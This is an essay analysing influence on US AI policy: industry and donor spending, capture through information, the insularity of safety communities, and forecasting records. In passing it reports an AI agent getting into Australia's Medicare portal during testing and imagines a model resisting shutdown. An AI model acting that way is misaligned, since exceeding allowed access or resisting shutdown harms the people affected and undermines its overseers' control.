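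The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and generally opposes AI regulation, particularly by the states. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) traced $25 million of its money to OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, and $100 million to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Meta started two super PACs of its own. The rival network, Public First, wants tighter rules. Anthropic had given it $20 million by June 2026, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic stipulated that its donation could not pay for election spending (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Both companies stress that they are independent of the groups.

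PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026) compiles federal filings through November 11. In those filings, groups that want lighter regulation spent $36.0 million on candidates, and groups that want stronger regulation spent $26.8 million. The groups that want lighter regulation also gave $47.0 million to other political committees, compared with $4.3 million from the groups that want stronger regulation, though some of this money may have moved between committees in the same network.

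The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state bill to make AI companies publish safety plans and disclose major incidents. Supporters of stronger regulation spent $15.0 million on his behalf, and opponents spent $8.2 million against him. Bores lost the primary despite the larger sum spent to support him, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring influence from spending.

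The advertisements were mostly about subjects other than AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA," and another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior." Groups that favor lighter AI regulation supported both candidates. Neither slogan tells voters anything about AI policy. The intended audience is probably politicians, who can see what happened to Bores and expect similar treatment if they sponsor a similar bill. Sledge traces this approach to the cryptocurrency industry, which in 2024 punished its critics and rewarded its friends in both parties.

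### What the money has bought

The AI industry's political spending has bought it access to government. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI. Issue One says the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026.

The industry's mixed record on policy suggests that it has not fully captured the government. A ban on state AI rules, which many of the companies wanted, failed twice in Congress within five months of 2025. President Trump then issued an executive order challenging state rules. But in June 2026 the government halted the launch of Fable, an Anthropic model, over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission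 later sent civil subpoenas to both Anthropic and OpenAI. The super PACs also retreated, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The campaign finance observers Sledge interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become.

Companies can also lobby for public support, not only against rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said they were pressing just as hard for "an affirmative government industrial policy," meaning public support for building AI. They may well have been more successful at winning that support than their losses on regulation suggest.

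### Capture through information

This argument is most visibly about money, but it is also, more subtly, about who supplies policymakers with facts. That concern would apply even if companies gave nothing to campaigns.

Suppose an aide has to advise a senator on whether companies should test models for dangerous abilities before release. Nobody in the office knows how such tests work, what they cost or which ones a company could cheat, and government pay is too low to attract someone who does. The aide asks an expert, who most likely works for a developer or for a group with a stake in the answer. The expert may be honest and still choose which risks to mention and which remedies to call practical. The aide can't check the answer, and calls the same person the next time a question comes up.

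After a year of this, the office may see AI much as its source does, even if no one has lied or paid a bribe. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how officials who know they are ignorant sensibly turn to experts, who are "not disinterested."

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI. The channel that came up most was agenda-setting, influence over which issues government takes up in the first place:

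| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favored some goals too heavily. The numbers show which channels experts think of, but not how much influence passes through each. The study's first author was a fellow at RAND, a think tank that critics place inside the donors' network. This doesn't discredit the interviews, but it suggests that outside researchers on this subject are hard to find.

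In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for one kind of capture in public comments to federal agencies. An agency usually has to invite and consider such comments before it makes a rule. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned that well-resourced firms can control this process by submitting more technical information than anyone else can handle. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared these sources across types of commenter.

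Businesses cited less in their comments than most other organizations did. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups included more than twice as many citations as businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work, but 64% of their own research that they cited had not yet passed peer review.

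This is good evidence that companies aren't overwhelming regulators with citations, but weaker evidence against capture through information in general. The most valuable information a developer can give an official is unpublished information about its own models, which a citation count would miss. Public comments also leave out private contact, such as a phone call to an aide. Tran and colleagues themselves point out that the industry has a large advantage in lobbying, testimony and the media.

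### The donors' network in 2023

The complaint against donors became prominent in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism and had long worried that AI could threaten human survival.

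In 2022 Open Philanthropy effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology fellows in government and think tanks, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a nonprofit pay the salary of someone who works in Congress or a federal agency, so a senator's office could get a specialist without paying for one. Horizon said it did not direct fellows to particular offices.

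In 2023, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who worked most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

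Critics made two objections. The first was about conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of POGO said that fellows shouldn't draft laws or educate legislators on subjects where their backers might gain. The second objection was about licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that it would protect the few companies able to comply with it.

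The second objection, which Raji held, was that a focus on extinction would steer legislators away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might get only "one shot" at AI and would have to choose what to do with it.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the group had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, and called the idea of a financial motive "misguided." He argued that strict rules for the most powerful models would burden large companies and help smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program had no policy goals and did not screen for beliefs about long-term risk. In an August 2022 document, however, Open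 Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but what they did there is less clear. Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI. An aide at the Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and science funding, and the committee later hired that person full-time. The article's best evidence of influence concerns Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who was not a Horizon fellow. Alstott wrote in April 2023 that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. When he testified that September, Senator Mitt Romney said testimony like his had "underscored the fright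 that exists in my soul." RAND received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023, but said funders had no influence over its recommendations.

Matsakis (2023), in Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, described new think tanks with similar concerns and reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. Some of that money reached the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy through another organization. An entrepreneur said he was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, and anonymous donors from technology and finance had started the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which had met two dozen lawmakers within about two months. The founders of these two groups had once been active in effective altruism, so they plausibly belonged to the same social circle even if they didn't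 share funders.

### Humans First and paid creators

By 2026 the same movement was also trying to reach ordinary voters, and its opponents accused it of disguising itself.

Humans First began as a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early money from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 it brought left-wing and right-wing activists together in a New York church hall. A month later it became a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that some Trump allies suspected an "astroturf" operation, in which wealthy interests pose as a popular movement.

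Kremer replied that the group had separated from the center before she joined, that Moskovitz had not funded the center for several years, and that she had taken nothing from him: "I don't know who he is." Donors do seem to have paid to start the group. But Bannon and dozens of other Trump supporters probably did not need Moskovitz's money to distrust large technology companies. Because of Mythos, the administration was reportedly considering something similar to the letter's main demand, so the letter's effect is hard to isolate.

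The Examiner also reported a claim by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion over six years. That sum includes general grantmaking and left-of-center political causes, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI policy.

Other groups pay people with large online audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program whose creators had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

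Paying to reach an audience does not guarantee that people will believe the message. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. The videos are also closer to ordinary political advertising than to capture, because no official depends on them for expertise. They could still change which harms constituents raise with their representatives. According to the Seismic Foundation, whose marketing specialists work on AI safety, the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible worries about AI.

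The loudest critics of the AI safety movement have interests of their own. David Sacks, the former White House adviser who blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, has started an AI super PAC. He has also accused Anthropic of keeping liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda," according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In his account, fear of extinction is itself a company's lobbying strategy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who is deeply worried about AI, makes nearly the opposite criticism. He denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the labs, but thinks many of them may be "too cozy" with AI companies to propose rules that would really hurt those companies.

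### Expertise has to come from somewhere

If a government office refused to speak to anyone with a stake in AI, it would have few experts to consult. In a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, von Knebel accepts that dependence on companies makes capture more likely, but argues that some new risks may be visible only to people close to frontier development. Each way of getting that knowledge into government has a drawback. For instance, lending specialists to agencies builds expertise but also raises the suspicion that they will go back to their old employers.

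Horizon's defenders and its critics agree that government needs more expertise of its own. Zwetsloot told Politico that government should ideally employ permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it, and that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would become unnecessary. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and independent funding for research. If they are right, the remedy for capture is to change who pays the experts. Moving engineers and legislators further apart would do little, because legislators without expert staff would still need outside advice.

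### Rivals who partly cancel out

The super PAC filings contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Anthropic and OpenAI also want different laws, and both have to compete for influence with industries that AI threatens. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies among the groups that could try to sway a central AI regulator. It adds that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, which weakens the case for Raji's fear about licensing. The companies were divided even on licensing in 2023, when Altman urged Congress to require licenses and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said they looked like "picking winners."

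A senator who hears from both networks will at least learn that informed people disagree. But the networks offset each other's influence mainly on how strictly to regulate the most powerful models, and neither was set up to press the concerns that Raji and Venkatasubramanian raised. Merve Hickok, who heads the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy, thinks the money on both sides has polarized policymakers at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. In Raji's view, the civil society groups that briefed Congress on civil rights in 2023 had far less money and organization than the donors' network.

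### What this view predicts

If policymakers overlook AI risk because they are separated from developers, more contact should make them pay more attention to catastrophe. The capture view predicts that contact also changes which risks they attend to, depending on who makes contact. An office that hears mainly from company lobbyists should talk more about competition with China and the burden of state laws. An office whose adviser worries about extinction should talk more about bioweapons and loss of control. In both, problems that no well-funded group raises should get less attention. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that this has happened to addiction and the loss of human skills, because the industry has so much power over how people understand AI safety.

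Some of what legislators report fits this view. Several of the British legislators ControlAI briefed had heard from technology companies mainly about AI's benefits, while Romney became frightened after testimony about catastrophe.

The strongest form of the prediction, that extinction would push other harms off the agenda, has mostly not held up in Congress. Jasmine Sun still heard most about data centers and children's safety in Washington. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms of some kind, so Congress has evidently kept paying attention to AI.

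A fairer test would compare what each office worked on before and after it took a fellow or began meeting a company's lobbyists. Even that comparison would be tricky, because an office that asks for an AI fellow has probably already decided that AI matters and may have chosen a fellow who shares its concerns.

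## The view that alarm is a local belief and distance a useful filter

While the critics of donors and lobbyists object to the people who advise the government on AI, other skeptics object to the advice itself. They think people in and around the AI companies have persuaded one another that superintelligence is close. In their view, Washington will notice a useful product or a serious accident anyway, and its distance from the companies filters out the fears of a few thousand people who know each other.

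Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case against treating AI as exceptional. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because someone has to turn each new ability into a product, and organizations then have to change how they work. They think superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. They also think people can keep control of AI with fairly ordinary engineering, such as audits, automatic shutoffs and limits on what a system can access. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they wrote that people could call this view skeptical "only in the Silicon Valley bubble".

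Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, complained that policymakers listen to AI companies instead of the wider research field. Investment in these companies depends heavily on the promise of AGI, so they have a reason to describe each new model as a step toward it. Salvaggio was writing mainly about hype, but hype and alarm both depend on the belief that AI will soon be extremely powerful. Salvaggio also described a "filter that sorts believers from unbelievers," since few students train for a career they think impossible. If this is right, an outsider should discount what the companies' staff say, even if they are all sincere.

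### How a community comes to agree

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how these beliefs spread. It covers the web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions through which people who worry about AI decide what to believe. It opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and chooses a career in reducing risks from AI. The student then takes a job building language models and reads the forums' research papers in the evenings. Someone on this path gets friends, reading, job leads and professional standing from mostly the same people, and has less and less reason to talk to anyone who disagrees.

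Much of this happens outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who worry about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect social pressure. They wrote in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to show commitment to the cause. Jasmine Sun noticed a similar uniformity among AI researchers. Almost all of them gave the same answer when asked what advice they would give a normal 17-year-old, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Sun.

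None of this shows that the beliefs are false. Ahmed and colleagues describe how a community forms its views, and a close-knit community can be right. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that nobody should reject a view merely because its holders bypass peer review, but they say the safety community's views deserve no special deference.

The study also weakens the case for distance as a filter. Ahmed and colleagues emphasize that members of the community have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organizations. An official who hears the same warning from an engineer, a professor and a think tank fellow may count them as three independent sources, even if all three learned it on the same forum. Two of them may also work in Washington, so geographic distance would not filter out their warnings.

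The commercial motive is harder to judge. Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." A company that wanted only to sound powerful would not need to ask for the means to slow itself down. But the request commits the signatories to little until somebody builds the tools, and investors may like to hear that a company is close to automating research.

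### Ten witnesses or one

The argument about shared beliefs is really about how to count witnesses, and a small made-up example makes it clearer.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a particular danger from AI is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that an engineer who studies the evidence alone has a 60% chance of becoming alarmed if the danger is real and a 30% chance if it isn't. Because alarm is twice as likely if the danger is real, meeting one alarmed engineer should double the official's odds to 2 to 19, or about 10%. Meeting ten alarmed engineers who each studied the evidence separately should double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 19, or about 98%.

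Now suppose that one engineer studied the evidence and the other nine took that person's word for it. The nine would have agreed whether or not the danger was real, so their agreement adds no evidence, and the official should stay at about 10%. If three engineers studied the evidence separately and seven followed them, the odds are 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%.

Selection can make a team's agreement even less informative than copying does. Suppose all ten engineers studied the evidence separately, but the company attracts only people who came away alarmed. Even in the safe world, 30 of every 100 engineers become alarmed, which is enough to staff a team of ten. A visitor will therefore meet ten alarmed engineers in either world and should keep the 5% estimate. To learn anything from the team's opinions, the visitor would have to know how many people studied the same evidence, were not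 alarmed and went to work elsewhere.

Real communities fall somewhere between these cases, and nobody knows where, but the official does not end up below 5% in any of them. Copying and selection are reasons to give a warning less weight, possibly none, but they are not evidence that the danger is unreal. A policymaker who becomes more confident of safety after hearing a warning from the Bay Area is also making a mistake.

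The discount also applies to skeptics, whose views may also come from their colleagues and teachers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI researchers have always herded around popular ideas, citing the field's neglect of neural networks for many decades. An official who polled the field in those years would have heard widespread doubt about the approach behind today's AI.

### What developers, researchers and forecasters expect

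If alarm is local, it should fade as one moves away from the frontier developers. It does, though less neatly than the skeptics suggest.

Salvaggio relied on a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, and reported that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a good reason to doubt that the whole field shared the companies' confidence in early 2025. But the question was about a method, not a date, so a researcher could think that scaling alone would fail and still expect someone to find the missing idea within five years. Nor was it about catastrophe. The survey also found that 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly, a preference that many people worried about AI would share.

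Worry about catastrophe is fairly common in surveys of the wider field. In an AI Impacts survey of thousands of researchers, which Field (2025) cites in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor think such surveys mislead because worried researchers may be more likely to respond, and because people become AI researchers partly out of a belief that AI can change the world. Both objections are fair, but a belief held by a large minority of respondents in a survey that size isn't confined to one metropolitan area.

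Outside forecasters have been less alarmed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which experts and "superforecasters," people with unusually good records of predicting events, tried to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more. Few participants changed their minds, although the organizers paid them to be persuasive.

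Estimates of when AGI will arrive also differ widely. Aschenbrenner thought 2027 plausible, and the labs said in their joint statement that leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research." In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Under the study's demanding definition, AI had to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The question asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, so each answer was partly a guess about other people's opinions. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report after readers found an error in how it handled a similar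 question. The national security officials surveyed in 2026 expected human-level AI around 2032, so these specialists in Washington were closer to the view in San Francisco than the forecasters were.

The panel tests more directly whether belief in fast progress is local. In one round its 277 experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 think tank researchers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). If the belief were local to the industry, its members' forecasts should differ from the economists'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the four groups. Employees of frontier developers could still hold unusual views, because "industry professional" is a much broader category.

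### Where the worry is concentrated

Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, including 73 academics, 18 people in industry and ten AI safety researchers. They rated statements from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree. The average scores for five of the statements were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
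| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' views differed considerably from everyone else's, as the local-belief view predicts. But people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, which is some evidence against the idea that companies spread alarm for profit. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge, England, about 5,000 miles from San Francisco, so whatever they had in common was social and intellectual.

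Field also found that the people least familiar with ideas from AI safety worried least. One such idea is scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not having read the research. If so, the doubters aren't impartial judges, and their lack of worry should be discounted too.

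The figures fit the opposite explanation equally well, that people who already fear AI read about it and those who find the fear silly never learn the vocabulary. The correlations are also weak. Calling the risks overstated had a correlation of −0.23 with familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. That correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

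The survey included a small experiment that should have helped separate the two explanations. Field randomly assigned participants a short text to read. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. This counts a bit against the idea that unfamiliarity keeps people calm, but five minutes of reading is a weak treatment and only 87 people got that far. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded to the survey at all.

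### Who predicted AI progress better

Some forecasts of AI progress can now be scored for accuracy. By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, as it explained in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests by 2024 or 2025. For each of the four, the table gives the probability each group assigned in 2022 to the actual outcome.

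| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone using the tournament's risk estimates to prefer the superforecasters', because in earlier research trained forecasters had beaten experts in their own fields.

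Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the clean energy questions. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were more optimistic about both technologies, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about carbon capture. The skeptics may well be right that people tend to overrate the technology they work on, but even the enthusiasts may have underestimated AI. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

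Newer forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast for 2025 about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of the hacking skills that alarmed the White House the next spring. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same forecasters underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

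In April and May 2026 the forecasting panel still underestimated the pace. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures the longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time, in hours of skilled human work. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that METR put a preview of Mythos at 3.1 hours on May 8, while the survey was still open, so most of the expected increase had come in less than three weeks.

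People close to the developers have often erred in the other direction, expecting progress sooner than it came. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 16, 2026* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and his co-writers judged progress in 2025 to have run at nearly 65% of the pace they had predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Industry leaders' public predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small unsigned website, had settled five well-known predictions by September, and only the Olympiad gold medal had come true on time. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. However, the site picks the most attention-grabbing claims and counts a prediction that comes true a few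 months late as a miss.

An official who believed the chief executives would therefore have prepared too early, and one who believed the superforecasters of 2022 would have prepared too late. Distance largely replaced the exaggeration with an error in the other direction. In the nine months to spring 2026, the superforecasters' expectations of AI's impact by 2040 rose about twice as much as the experts'.

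In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction is now close to being settled. Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* that on September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

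Teams of professionals have kept up with AI systems a little longer. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 their lead had been 20 points. The prediction is still literally true, and a tie is roughly what it implies, because it assumes that skilled people are already near the limit of what anyone can foresee. It will have failed if the AI systems pull clearly ahead over the next few seasons.

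### Right about the technology, wrong about society

The 2025 forecasters who predicted benchmarks well but misjudged the public had a precedent in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call the essay's technical predictions "eerily accurate," but say its predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction. Kokotajlo conceded this to one of them. This is only one essay, and people remember it because so much of it came true.

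An official who has spent a career on hospital regulation may be better placed than an AI researcher to guess how an AI tool will go wrong in a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a hospital software company tested a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and found it accurate, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been picking up cases that doctors had already spotted. The problem didn't show up in the developer's own data, and hospitals discovered it.

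Narayanan and Kapoor base their whole position on the claim that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, which leaves governments time to act in between. An incident in the summer of 2026 counts against that claim, because OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare portal before any deployment in the usual sense. They could reply that a test with internet access is a kind of deployment, and that restricting the agent's access, one of the controls they recommend, would have kept it out of the portal.

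They also admit that their thesis might be entirely wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. In a lecture in May 2026, Clark argued that AI can't be treated as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects, and the labs say in their statement that they may be close to automating AI research. Clark has an obvious stake in this. But both sides agree that AI improving itself would do most to settle their dispute, and officials can ask for evidence about it.

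### No record on catastrophe

Someone who has correctly predicted the pace of AI progress has answered one objection to the alarm, that AI will never be capable enough to be dangerous. But no one has a track record of predicting whether people could control AI that capable.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of the various risks to humanity. An official therefore can't gauge the long-term danger simply by listening to the best short-term forecasters.

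Scoring more forecasts wouldn't help much, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. The second forecaster greatly exaggerates the risk of rare disasters, but this hardly affects the scores. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred falls below 1%, and even on those events the two forecasters' logarithmic scores, a standard measure of accuracy, differ by only about a hundredth of a point. The average gap is then about 0.01 × 0.01, or one ten-thousandth of a point, which is far smaller than the variation due to chance. Reliably showing which forecaster was better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, or about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared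 errors.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base any policy on p(doom), the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, and the way officials have picked up these numbers supports them. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a techno-optimist's figure would be about a thousand times lower.

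An unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss at length why forecasters might exaggerate the risk but not why they might underestimate it, on the ground that those who want to restrict people's freedom must justify their estimates. This is a view about who bears the burden of proof in a democracy. Someone who places that burden on a company building something its own staff call dangerous could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about forecasting and still want restrictions. They advise choosing policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, and rejecting limits on AI development.

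Letting outsiders check the claims would filter them better than distance does. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) raises the concern that the safety community relies too heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers publish their materials and disclose the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. When ten engineers say that a model resists being shut down, an official has to guess how many of them reached that conclusion independently. A government lab with access to the model could rerun their test if they published it.

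## The view that politics, not missing information, decides

People who think politics decides believe that members of Congress have heard the warnings by now and act for other reasons. Even if a government lab could rerun every alarming test, Congress might still do nothing. Party leaders choose which bills get a vote, and committee leaders dislike losing control of a subject. A bill's sponsor may face a hostile super PAC at the next election. Voters ask about their electricity bills, and anyone who proposes to slow American companies has to explain why China won't overtake them. On this view, only a disaster that everyone can see would overcome these obstacles.

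Some members of Congress say much the same. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, said in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. Senator Rick Scott's complaint was about Congress's record, not how much senators know about AI. He listed election security and the budget among the things Congress hadn't managed, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

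Representative Maxwell Frost has heard the warning about AI and expects little to come of it. At the April 2026 House roundtable where a colleague asked about "engineering our own destruction," Frost worried that in ten years "the house is on fire." According to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), Frost said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible limits in place, a doubt that another briefing on the danger would not have resolved.

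### Nine closed forums

In 2023 the Senate tried something close to what people who blame the distance between developers and policymakers recommend. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI and brought developers, critics and senators together in nine private "AI Insight Forums." He hosted them with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich.

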